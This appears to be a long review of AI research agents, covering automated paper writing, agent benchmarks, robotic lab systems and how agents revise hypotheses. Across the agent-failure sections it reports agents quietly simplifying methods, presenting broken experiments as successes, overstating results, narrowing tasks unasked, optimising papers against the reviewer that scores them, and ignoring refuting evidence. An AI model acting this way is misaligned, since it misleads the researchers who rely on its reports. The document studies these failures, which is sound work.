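One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45 percent of submissions. It reported a failed attempt to help neural networks generalise to new combinations of familiar parts. The other two papers did not meet the threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand, before the organisers' final review. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it, but Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific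 Publication* (2025) notes that they could still have rejected it.

People chose the papers but did not edit them. The team gave the system the workshop's broad theme and selected its most promising outputs at each stage. They chose papers that suited the workshop, were correctly formatted, and used code that ran without errors and implemented the idea. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, along with others and at a higher total cost. But the success rate of one in three applies only to papers that people had selected, and the rate for everything the system wrote could be much lower.

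The workshop was also less selective than the main conference, accepting 70 percent of submissions compared with 32 percent. The team reviewed all three papers themselves and judged none good enough for the conference. Sakana AI gives one example of an embarrassing citation error, in which the system credited a well-known type of network from 1997 to a 2016 book. Lu and colleagues report more serious faults across the system's output, including underdeveloped ideas and code that does not implement the idea in the paper.

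Human reviews are noisy too. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. One paper just above a workshop's threshold is good evidence that an agent can write a paper that reviewers take seriously, but little evidence of how often it can do so.

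### Four attempts and three failures

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a small study from January 2026, gives a better idea of what usually goes wrong because it also describes failed projects. It follows four ideas through a system with six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude Code wrote the programs and the papers. Three of the ideas required training complicated models or coordinating several agents in a simulation, and all three failed during implementation or evaluation.

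The fourth only required sampling answers from language models and measuring how much they varied. The system hypothesized that a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety training would produce inconsistent answers, which could be used to detect the attack. The method failed, and the system investigated why. Well-trained models refuse such prompts in nearly identical words, so the method wrongly classifies the prompts as safe. The paper was a borderline acceptance at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI as the main author and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

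The six failure modes in the study were:

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Bias towards training data | The agent kept using outdated software libraries after instructions to use newer ones |
| Simplifying under pressure | When training ran out of time, the agent replaced a new planning method with a basic standard one |
| Loss of memory | Baseline experiments used different settings from those in the plan |
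| Overexcitement | The agent described an error of exactly zero, produced by a broken experiment, as a successful test |
| Weak knowledge of the field | The agent chose a search depth of 50,000 for a job limited to six hours of computing |
| Poor scientific taste | The agent designed experiments too simple to support a conclusion, and ran some with only one random seed |

The simplification matters most to people who read only the final paper. The code runs and produces numbers, but those numbers are no longer about the original idea. In another case, the standard method that the agent used as a baseline performed 95 percent below its published level, and the agent made the comparison anyway.

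The team estimated that the successful project was 95 percent autonomous. People still selected the idea, gave some guidance during the experiments and toned down exaggerated claims in the paper. Four projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the models used are now more than a year old. But the successful project had the simplest experiments, and its mistakes were the easiest to repair.

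### The Agentic Scientist

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes Sakana AI's newest system, which addresses several of these problems. The system separates the agent that proposes an idea from the agent that tests it. The first agent can read earlier results but cannot run anything. It has to write a contract with a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, a plan, and a list of checks. The second agent writes and runs the code. Passing every check completes the contract, but a program becomes the new best version only if it is correct and has a higher score. A program that replaces the original idea with a different one might improve the score and still fail the checks.

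Several workers test different hypotheses in parallel and share their conclusions. The system then runs baselines and ablations. The writing agent has to link each claim in the paper to a source in the results, and another agent checks the paper for overstatement.

People used a development version of the system to write a paper on error diffusion, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual method. They chose the topic, the benchmarks and the initial checks, one of which prohibited the system from reintroducing backpropagation indirectly. The system worked out how to extend error diffusion from two categories to many and found adjustments that made training more stable. The ALIFE 2026 conference accepted the paper as a talk after one reviewer recommended strong acceptance, one weak acceptance and one weak rejection.

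Before submission, people inserted text equal to 17.5 percent of the draft and deleted 10.7 percent. They removed citations that did not support the text and added statistical analyses. They also changed a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one to say that the two were on a par.

The system also worked alone on problems set by people. One concerned a method that converts a document into small changes to a language model's weights, so that the model can answer questions about the document without rereading it. The method splits a long document into chunks, and the model tended to confuse facts from different chunks. Redesigning the network or adding training objectives left accuracy at 51.7 percent or below. Using the question to select chunks raised it to 90.8 percent, and further changes to how the text was divided and trimmed raised it to 98.0 percent. This run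 used Claude Opus 5. The agent diagnosed the problem as a failure to choose the right chunk, but so far this diagnosis holds only for an artificial test in which the model has to find one number in a long text.

Lange and colleagues write that fully autonomous research agents have a limited "ideation radius" and search too short-sightedly. An agent tends to make small changes that improve the score immediately, and can end up as little more than a flexible tool for tuning settings. This is partly due to the scoring. Suppose the current program scores 75, and a new design scores 70 at first but would reach 80 after a week of tuning. An agent that keeps only immediate improvements will discard the new design unless it can finish the tuning within one cycle. Parallel workers make this less likely, as does the option in their system to clear old history so that it does not bias later ideas. The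 team's other remedy is human direction, which the system is designed to work with or without.

Other agents have the same habit. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes runs in which the agent had varied ideas at first, found within an hour that one component helped, and often spent the rest of the time adjusting seeds and learning rates around it. Claude Code repeatedly presented a standard schedule for lowering the learning rate as a creative breakthrough, and an agent that overestimates the novelty of its ideas this much has little reason to look for others.

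### ScientistTwo and the papers it started from

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest recent claim, that an agent already writes better papers than people do. Its agent was given 107 problems from papers accepted at three leading conferences. For each problem, it looked for weaknesses in the published method, proposed and tested improvements, ran ablations and wrote a paper. The main experiments used Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, and each problem took about two and a half days and cost $3,765 on average.

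ScientistTwo improved on the published method in 86 cases, or 80 percent. The average gain was 25.2 percent, but the median was 7.7 percent, so a few very large gains account for much of the average. An audit found that the scores it checked could be reproduced from the code. However, the system refined its ideas against the same benchmarks used to measure the reported gains, so some gains may be overstated.

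The claim about quality depends on two automated reviewers. ScholarPeer also gave feedback during the writing, and the system revised its papers until they scored at least 8 out of 10 or it reached a limit on the number of rounds. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer had no part in the process. Their average ratings were:

| Papers | ScholarPeer | Stanford Agentic Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistTwo (86) | 7.5 | 5.7 |
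| Accepted at ICLR 2026 (5) | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Accepted at NeurIPS 2025 (38) | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Highlighted at ICML 2026 (64) | 6.9 | 6.1 |

The ScholarPeer column is poor evidence because ScientistTwo had revised its papers to score higher with that reviewer. With the independent reviewer, ScientistTwo's lead over the NeurIPS papers shrinks to 0.2 points, and its papers score lower than the ICML papers. The comparison also leaves out the 21 problems on which ScientistTwo failed.

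Revisions can raise a reviewer's score without improving the paper. On the problems from ICML, the first round raised ScholarPeer's average from 5.2 to 6.9 and the independent reviewer's acceptance rate from 49 to 73.5 percent, so the extra experiments probably helped. The second round raised ScholarPeer's average again, to 7.6, but the independent reviewer's acceptance rate fell to 69.4 percent.

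The independent reviewer, which is the outside tool that Kirgis and colleagues' agents trusted too much, may also be lenient. It recommended accepting early drafts of papers whose final versions the human experts firmly rejected.

Nine people also reviewed 33 of ScientistTwo's papers alongside the human ones. They rated the two groups equal overall, but preferred ScientistTwo's papers for their range of experiments and, very slightly, the human papers for the soundness of their methods. Nam and colleagues say the system does not yet consistently match the papers that conferences highlight. Parity would still be remarkable, but ScientistTwo started each project with a problem that people had found worthwhile, a working method and a set of benchmarks, all of which the original researchers had to find.

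### When the authors grade the answer

Kirgis and colleagues removed most of that help. In each of their two projects, the agents received only the central question of an unpublished NeurIPS submission, not its method or findings, and the original authors graded the results. One question concerned the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a tabular model's input data no longer resembles the data it can handle.

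The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

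The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Small tests, partly on artificial data, then led the agents to give up these hypotheses too soon. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 for model use unspent.

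A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem with money. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for large experiments or writing. It improved on the earlier run by finding a dataset with real changes to test its method on, but it made no new contribution.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample, and that the graders had their own answers to compare the work with and knew an AI had written it. Some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model. These limitations are good reasons not to extend the result to every kind of research. But an agent left half its budget unspent, which a bias against unfamiliar methods would hardly explain.

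Agents also have difficulty carrying out research directions that scientists have chosen. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists from US national laboratories proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, and agents attempted them. The results were unreliable and incomplete. The agents checked their work too leniently, seldom abandoned a failing approach, and reduced the scope of the task without being asked. More running time did not reliably lead to better papers.

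### Fifteen percent of a human method

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had not seen this method. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

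GPT-5.6 Sol achieved about 15 percent of the score gain that the human method produced, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Their write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better, without fully matching the human method, but that method was in their training data, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

ScientistTwo beat published methods on most of its problems, but it started from a good recent method and could succeed with a 2 percent improvement. Epoch AI's agents had to make the larger jump from the older method to the new one. Epoch AI's experiment covers only one invention, and other ideas may be easier to find.

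### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Most research consists of smaller tasks than inventing a method, and here the figures are changing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete, without help, the tasks that the company's researchers hand to them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. It varies widely by type of work:

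| Task | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| All tasks of two to four hours | 46% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents are strong at watching tests but weak at core software engineering. This makes it harder to say simply that agents are good at engineering and bad at judgement. Monitoring suits them because a crashed or stalled run usually leaves clear signs. Code that serves models, by contrast, has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system, and some of those requirements may not be written down. The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate, so a harder mix would lower them even if the agents stayed the same.

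Tests with checkable answers give much higher figures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. This length reached up to 27 hours for the best public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months. By comparison, OpenAI's agents completed roughly half of the tasks that take two to four hours. The two figures are not directly comparable because the models and definitions of success differ, but a gap this large suggests that tests cannot score much of what makes everyday research difficult.

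Across these results, agents fairly consistently do best when someone has supplied a starting point and a score that measures what matters, as with ScientistTwo's benchmarks. They do worse when they must decide whether an experiment was large enough, whether a negative result means the idea is wrong, or whether a tie counts as a success. Agents face these decisions throughout a project, even when they are given a good question at the start.

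The newest models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says its people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

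## Running experiments in a physical laboratory

When a machine-learning experiment crashes, an agent can fix the code and run it again, but a failed experiment in a physical laboratory may have used up the sample. A base model produces only text, so an agent in the laboratory also depends on a longer chain of software, machines and people to turn that text into a measurement.

### From a written plan to a measurement

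Suppose an agent plans to dilute a dye by half eleven times in a row. Software, or a second language model, translates the plan into a machine-readable protocol that gives the source, destination, volume and pipette height for every transfer. A program checks the protocol against the laboratory's stock and equipment. A robot then carries out the protocol, an instrument returns data, and the agent interprets them.

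Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, describe VERID, Google's software for connecting agents to a pipetting robot. VERID maintains a digital twin, a running model of the workspace that records where each item is and how much liquid each well should hold. It tries every protocol on a copy of the twin before the robot moves. The team tested it with food colouring and water, which are cheap and easy to measure. Even with such simple materials, every link in the chain can fail:

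| Link | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Plan | The agent wants to dilute a liquid in a container too small for the result |
| Protocol | The code is valid but lowers eight pipette tips, spanning 72.0 mm, into a trough 71.2 mm long |
| Check | The digital twin has the wrong volume for a well |
| Execution | A tip presses against the bottom of a well and lets no liquid out |
| Instrument data | A concentrated dye exceeds the range the camera can record |
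| Interpretation | The agent blames a working pipette for an error in the others |

VERID detected the problem with the trough, and the agent switched to seven tips. It did not detect the blocked tips, because the twin tracks volumes and positions but not all liquid behavior. In that test, each step diluted most of the dyes by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 instead of 2. Over eleven steps, this error gives roughly a 60-fold dilution instead of a 2,048-fold one. The agent suspected poor mixing. A person watched the video and found that the robot was pipetting at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected and the plastic partly blocked some tips. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing through the full depth brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

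The agent did better with a later fault. Samples from the eighth pipette channel absorbed 28 to 47 percent less light than the others, so the channel appeared to be defective. The agent stopped and designed an equipment test. With dry tips, all eight channels delivered the same amount. When channels 1 to 7 first mixed the concentrated dye, channel 8 read low again, but when channels 2 to 8 did the mixing, channel 1 read low instead. The low reading was correct, because mixing had coated the insides of the other seven tips with dye, which added about 41 percent to what they delivered. Repeating the original protocol would have reproduced the error.

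### Why a retry can spoil a sample

A program that crashes usually leaves its input files unchanged, so running it again is harmless. But suppose a robot loses its connection after adding an enzyme to the first 40 of 96 wells. Restarting the run would give those 40 wells a double dose. Continuing from well 41 is better, but after a long pause the first 40 reactions will have run much longer than the rest. The right response depends on what is in each well, which can't be determined from the code alone.

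VERID keeps its record of the workspace when a run fails. In one test, communication failed while the robot was working on the fourth of four dyes, and the agent continued from that point without repeating the first three. In another, the plate reader reported an error after all the pipetting was complete. The agent had the plate moved out, calibrated the empty reader and took the measurement. Such delays matter more in experiments with living cells, which keep growing while the agent works out what to do, than in these tests with coloured water.

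### Coscientist

In 2023, Coscientist provided an early demonstration that a language model could work through much of this chain. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes how it combined GPT-4 with searches of the literature and equipment documentation, a program for running code, and laboratory automation. Li and colleagues note that, as part of a physical task, it also interpreted measurements of how samples absorb ultraviolet and visible light.

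*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* concludes that such systems can automate parts of the experimental loop within a limited apparatus, but are far from being general scientists that can work unattended. Much of their autonomy comes from reliable scheduling software, calibrated instruments and error handling written for the specific equipment.

Physical experimentation remains the less developed side of the field. Google has extended Co-Scientist from generating hypotheses to writing protocols and machine-level code, but *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes sustained physical experimentation by agents as comparatively underexplored.

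### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

The largest recent example connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston run by Ginkgo Bioworks. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The method mixes DNA for the desired protein with a lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, and adds salts, sugars, amino acids and other reagents. The test protein glows green, so a plate reader can measure how much each reaction produced.

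GPT-5 designed plates of 384 wells. Each plate held four copies of 78 recipes, plus controls. Before a plate went to the robots, a program checked its layout, controls, reagents and volumes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that this step blocked "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but can't be carried out by a robot. After each round, GPT-5 received the results, wrote a notebook entry interpreting them and designed the next plates.

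| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 worked from its training alone |
| 1 | 32 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Extra reagents, which GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | Internet access, analysis tools and a paper on the best existing recipe, along with better lysate and DNA |
| 4 | 62 | Results from round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | A scoring guide by human experts for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

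These 480 plates were used to test 29,527 recipes in six months. Smith and colleagues also report totals of more than 580 plates and 36,000 recipes for the whole project, and OpenAI uses those figures. The cost of the protein fell 40 percent, from $698 per gram with the previous best recipe to $422. The previous recipe came from the laboratory of Michael Jewett at Stanford University, who told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

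The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of reaction mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields:

Previous recipe: $1,676 / 2.4 = $698

New recipe: $1,283 / 3.04 = $422

The new recipe is therefore both cheaper and more productive. But judging from the published figures, about $330 of the $390 saved per litre came from using less lysate and DNA. The standard protocol fixed both amounts in advance, at lower levels than in Jewett's recipe, so GPT-5 does not seem to have found this part of the saving. GPT-5 did find mixtures that made more protein despite the smaller amounts, with help from Ginkgo's improvements to the lysate and DNA. These improvements arrived in round 3 together with the internet access and Jewett's paper. The results then jumped, but nobody can say how much each change contributed.

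The $422 figure also comes from tests that people ran by hand in small tubes. In the robots' plates, where less oxygen reaches the mixture, the same recipe yielded only 0.29 grams per litre, compared with an estimated 0.25 for Jewett's. Another of GPT-5's recipes yielded 0.72 grams per litre in the plates and cost $430 per gram in the tubes, so it is arguably more useful. One of the new recipes produced visible amounts of six of twelve other proteins.

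Smith and colleagues report that only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 changed a required volume to make room for more reagents and overfilled the wells. In the other, it made a mistake converting nanolitres to microlitres, and the wells received only glucose and ribose. The rate is low, but it covers only designs that had passed the automatic check. The team had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail.

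The project did not test a Bayesian optimiser on the same reagents, so it doesn't show that a language model was better than the usual method. But GPT-5 did some things an optimiser could not have done. In its early notebook entries, it criticised the wide variation between copies of the same recipe, which was over 40 percent on some plates. Ginkgo's staff then changed several stock solutions, and the median variation fell to 17 percent. GPT-5 also proposed more than 20 new reagents, some of which ended up in the best recipes. They included cheap building blocks of RNA that were important in Jewett's recipe, and GPT-5 suggested them before it had access to that paper.

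### From 60,000 yeast facts to nine hypotheses

Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, gave their system a more open task than GPT-5's goal of improving one number. The system had to find new interactions between nutrients and stress in yeast. It comes from King's group and adds language-model agents to the line of robots that began with Adam. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes the system as an update of Eve.

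The system started with a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast, many of them about what happens when a strain lacks a certain gene. A program searched these facts for patterns using inductive logic programming, which learns general rules from examples and writes them as formal logic. It produced 735 logic programs, one of which picks out strains that are less resistant than normal to 0.1 molar lithium chloride.

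The next step linked these patterns to chemistry. An earlier study had measured amino acids in 4,678 yeast strains, each missing one gene. The system turned each pattern into a yes-or-no variable and fitted a linear regression for each amino acid:

amino acid level in strain s = β₀ + Σₚ βₚ xₛₚ

Here xₛₚ is 1 if strain s fits pattern p and 0 if it doesn't. The fitting method sets many coefficients βₚ to exactly zero, and each remaining one is a hypothesis. For example, a negative coefficient for arginine and the lithium pattern means that strains sensitive to lithium tend to contain less arginine, which suggests that adding arginine might protect yeast from lithium. Fitting produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids.

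The coefficients also determined the negative controls. If a pattern has a coefficient of zero for another amino acid, adding that amino acid should not have the predicted effect. If it does, the effect is not specific to the amino acid in the hypothesis.

Language models entered only after the system had a hypothesis and a control:

| Step | Method |
|---|---|
| Find patterns among the facts | Inductive logic programming |
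| Link patterns to amino acids and rank the hypotheses | Linear regression |
| Explain the hypothesis and draft several experimental plans | GPT-4o |
| Pick the best plan | GPT-4o, in a second role |
| Turn the plan into a machine-readable protocol | GPT-4o, in a third role, with automatic checks and up to three new attempts |
| Lay out the plate and calculate pipetting volumes | Conventional software |
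| Analyse growth and test the hypothesis | Regression and other statistics |

Robots then grew the yeast for 20 hours while an instrument tracked its growth. Afterwards they broke the cells open, and a mass spectrometer measured the substances inside. The second measurement matters because each hypothesis has two parts: adding an amino acid should raise its level inside the cell, and the higher level should change the cell's resistance to a stress. Growth data alone could not show which part had failed.

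### Arginine and caffeine

In the first hypothesis, yeast with less arginine resists caffeine better. The system tested the reverse, that adding arginine makes caffeine more harmful. It measured growth as the area under each growth curve and fitted a model of this form:

log(growth) = b₀ + b₁ × caffeine + b₂ × arginine + b₃ × (caffeine × arginine)

The last term matters most. It is zero if the two substances act independently and negative if they do more damage together than expected from their separate effects.

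Caffeine alone reduced growth by 53.4 percent, and arginine alone reduced it by 2.5 percent for each millimole per litre. Combining them reduced growth by a further 19.0 percent for each millimole per litre of arginine. Because the model works with logarithms, the fractions of growth that remain multiply. With caffeine and 5 millimoles per litre of arginine, independent effects would leave 0.466 × 0.975⁵, or 41 percent, of normal growth. The interaction multiplies this by 0.81⁵, or 0.35, which leaves about 14 percent.

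The negative control was alanine, another amino acid. At the same concentration, its interaction with caffeine cut growth by 31.6 percent, compared with 65 percent for arginine. Because the control also had an effect, the evidence for a specific role of arginine depends on the difference between these two reductions. Mass spectrometry confirmed that arginine had risen inside the cells at the higher dose. Brunnsåker and colleagues think the explanation probably involves TORC1, a protein complex that regulates growth. Caffeine inhibits TORC1, and arginine is closely linked to its activity, but this experiment did not test that mechanism.

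### Three correct predictions out of nine

The system investigated nine hypotheses:

| | Added compound | Stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower |
| 2 | Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower |
| 3 | Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher |
| 4 | Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower |
| 5 | Lysine | Concentrated sucrose | Lower | Higher |
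| 6 | Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear effect |
| 7 | Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear effect |
| 8 | Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher |
| 9 | Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No clear effect |

The predicted effect on resistance appeared for hypotheses 1, 2 and 8, but hypothesis 1 was the only one for which the level inside the cell also changed as predicted. Glutamate, for instance, made spermine more harmful without building up in the cells, so some product of glutamate may be responsible. For hypothesis 3, the published summary reverses the two signs given in the text, but the prediction fails either way.

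Six of the nine tests found a clear effect, and the system had correctly predicted the direction of three of them. Random guessing would do as well on average, although six results are too few to show whether the system does better than chance. The regression seems to have been better at finding pairs of substances that interact than at predicting how they interact. This is still useful, because testing a wrong prediction can reveal a real effect. For example, the system had expected lysine to harm yeast in concentrated sucrose, but lysine strongly protected it.

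Another wrong prediction led to hypothesis 8. Glutamate had protected yeast from formic acid instead of harming it, and the alanine control had protected it even more, so the protection was not specific to glutamate. The system fitted a new regression to find which substances inside the acid-treated cells correlated with better growth. It chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked compound the laboratory had in stock, and put the new hypothesis through the same process. Aminoadipate increased growth under formic acid by 7 percent per millimole, relative to the growth expected from the separate effects of the two compounds.

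The closed loop worked as intended here, but the result is weak. Aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast. If one has already stopped most of the growth, adding the other can reduce it only slightly further, and this small additional effect can appear in the model as protection. Brunnsåker and colleagues warn of such saturation. The amount of aminoadipate inside the cells also did not rise as predicted.

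Hypothesis 9 needed no new experiment. The system found the relevant measurements in its own database, because proline had already served as the negative control for aminoadipate. These measurements showed no loss of resistance, so the hypothesis could be given lower priority.

### What people still did

Neither laboratory ran without people:

| | GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Brunnsåker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
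| Before the runs | Wrote all the robot protocols and the automatic checks | Defined the scope and built the system |
| Materials | Prepared lysate, DNA and stock solutions, and bought new reagents | Prepared stock solutions and reference samples |
| During the runs | Loaded and unloaded the machines and monitored them remotely | Moved some plates by hand, and carried scripts and data between machines with no network connection |
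| Decisions | Changed materials and tools between rounds | Reviewed every experimental plan for safety |

Better robots could take over moving plates, but the safety review is a decision, and mandatory approval would keep the yeast system at L2 on Li and colleagues' scale of autonomy, below Adam. The yeast system is more flexible than Adam, but that flexibility also lets it propose something dangerous, so a person has to check its proposals. People supervise Google's agents in a similar way, reviewing the molecular sequences, checking the plans and watching over the robot, as the journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*.

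Some of the work in the table also required scientific skill. Ginkgo's staff had to work out why a reagent was coming out of solution and how to dispense it accurately. OpenAI acknowledges that such practical details need experienced operators.

### What the agent adds, and what the rules add

Unlike the algorithm in a self-driving laboratory, an agent can check the experimental set-up and suggest changes to it. GPT-5 requested new reagents, for example, and Google's agent tested the pipettes. Sisson reports that A-Lab has since added an agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments.

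Agents can also pass on what they learn about a machine. Delley and colleagues had agents work out the composition of dye mixtures from camera images. One agent found that concentrated dye exceeded the camera's range and that small transfers were unreliable, and it left notes for the next agent. The error score fell from 307 to 58 on the next set of mixtures. In a parallel test, agents had to commit to the whole experiment before seeing any results, and the error score rose from 142 to 162 even with notes. These are single runs on different mixtures, but they suggest that such notes help most when an agent can still adjust the experiment in response to results.

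The language model had a smaller role in the yeast system. It connected abstract rules to practical experiments, and Brunnsåker and colleagues say that conventional rules could have replaced it in some steps, though this would have taken more time and expert work. It had trouble with hypotheses that combined several conditions, and sometimes confused the direction of an effect. Logic and regression produced the hypotheses, so each one followed from identifiable facts and measurements. This approach also limited the system to testing simple hypotheses that link one compound to one stress.

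Rules are also useful at the other end of the chain, between the protocol and the robot. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BioProAgent*, let a language model write a protocol but block it until it passes a fixed set of checks:

pass(P) = ∏ (over operations in P) ∏ (over limits of the machine) check(operation, limit)

Each check is 1 if the operation respects a limit, such as a centrifuge's maximum speed, and 0 if it doesn't. A single violation makes the product of the checks 0 and sends the protocol back for correction. In simulation, 95.6 percent of BioProAgent's output complied with the hardware limits, compared with 21.0 percent for an agent using the ReAct loop.

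Code can comply with a machine's limits and still set the wrong parameters, such as a centrifuge speed that is within range but incorrect. Language models that wrote the code when asked, without a loop, complied at least 97 percent of the time but got only 21 to 30 percent of the parameters right. BioProAgent got 61 percent right.

Catching that kind of error takes an experiment with a suitable control. In one of Google's tests, an agent screening molecules against the protein myoglobin identified one as an improvement. The robot had carried out the protocol, and the reading looked like a success. The team then added a control, which showed that the molecule did not really recognise myoglobin, 张 reports. The agent changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

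## Whether conclusions follow the evidence

Google's agent changed its design rules after the myoglobin control, but an agent working in a loop does not necessarily respond to results this way. It can run an experiment, add the result to its history and keep the same hypothesis regardless of the result.

### What a result should change

Belief revision means changing how strongly one holds a hypothesis when new evidence arrives, by as much as the evidence warrants. For an agent, "belief" is shorthand for the hypothesis it states and acts on. Suppose an agent is identifying an unknown compound and gives a probability of 0.8 to one candidate, an isopropyl ester. The isopropyl group should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal comes from only three. If the compound were the ester, a misleading reading like this might turn up 2 percent of the time. If it were something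 else, a signal from three hydrogens might turn up half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the ester falls to

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.14

The agent should now look for another structure. The probabilities in this example are invented, but the compound comes from a published agent trace. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that simulated the spectrum of this ester, compared it with the measured one and noticed that the simulation showed six hydrogens where the measurement showed three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Shortly afterwards, it reasoned that simulations can have errors and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer. But an isopropyl group has six of these hydrogens regardless of the simulation's accuracy.

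### Twenty-five thousand runs in eight domains

That trace comes from a study of more than 25,000 agent runs. Ríos-García and colleagues combined three base models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B) with two simple scaffolds, the ReAct loop and one in which the base model calls its tools through a structured interface.

In four of the eight domains, the agent mainly has to carry out a well-understood procedure. These domains are simulating molecules, building model surfaces, training a predictive model and operating an atomic force microscope. In three others, the agent has to form and test hypotheses to identify dissolved metal ions by adding reagents to a limited sample, work out the wiring of a hidden resistor network from measurements between its terminals, or deduce a molecule's structure from its spectra. The eighth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, falls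 between these two groups.

The best agents came close to a perfect score when simulating molecules and building surfaces with guidance, but no agent reached 60 percent on the hardest versions of the ion and spectrum tasks.

To find out what made the difference, the team also gave each base model short questions that tested its knowledge and its reasoning in each domain. They estimated ability from the answers using a standard model from educational testing:

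P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the base model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. The team then used these abilities, along with the domain, the scaffold and other set-up details, to predict success on the full tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variance, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1 percent, and the scaffold for 1.5 percent.

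Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the agents' reasoning. The 1.5 percent figure is weak support for this conclusion, because it comes from a comparison of only two basic scaffolds. Neither had a critic, a planner or a separate memory, and each run was limited to 20 to 40 calls to the base model.

### Turning a trace into a graph

To study the agents' reasoning, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label 626 traces from the ReAct agents in two stages. It first marked each message as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment or a commitment to an answer. It then drew arrows between the marked items, such as from a hypothesis to the experiment that tests it, or from a result to the hypothesis it contradicts. A program searched the resulting graphs for specific patterns. It counts a result with no outgoing arrow as ignored evidence. If a result contradicts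 a hypothesis and the agent then replaces that hypothesis, it counts a revision driven by refutation.

By the program's count, the agent ignored evidence in 68 percent of traces and revised a claim because evidence refuted it in 26 percent. It stated a hypothesis that it never tested in 53 percent, and it ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7 percent.

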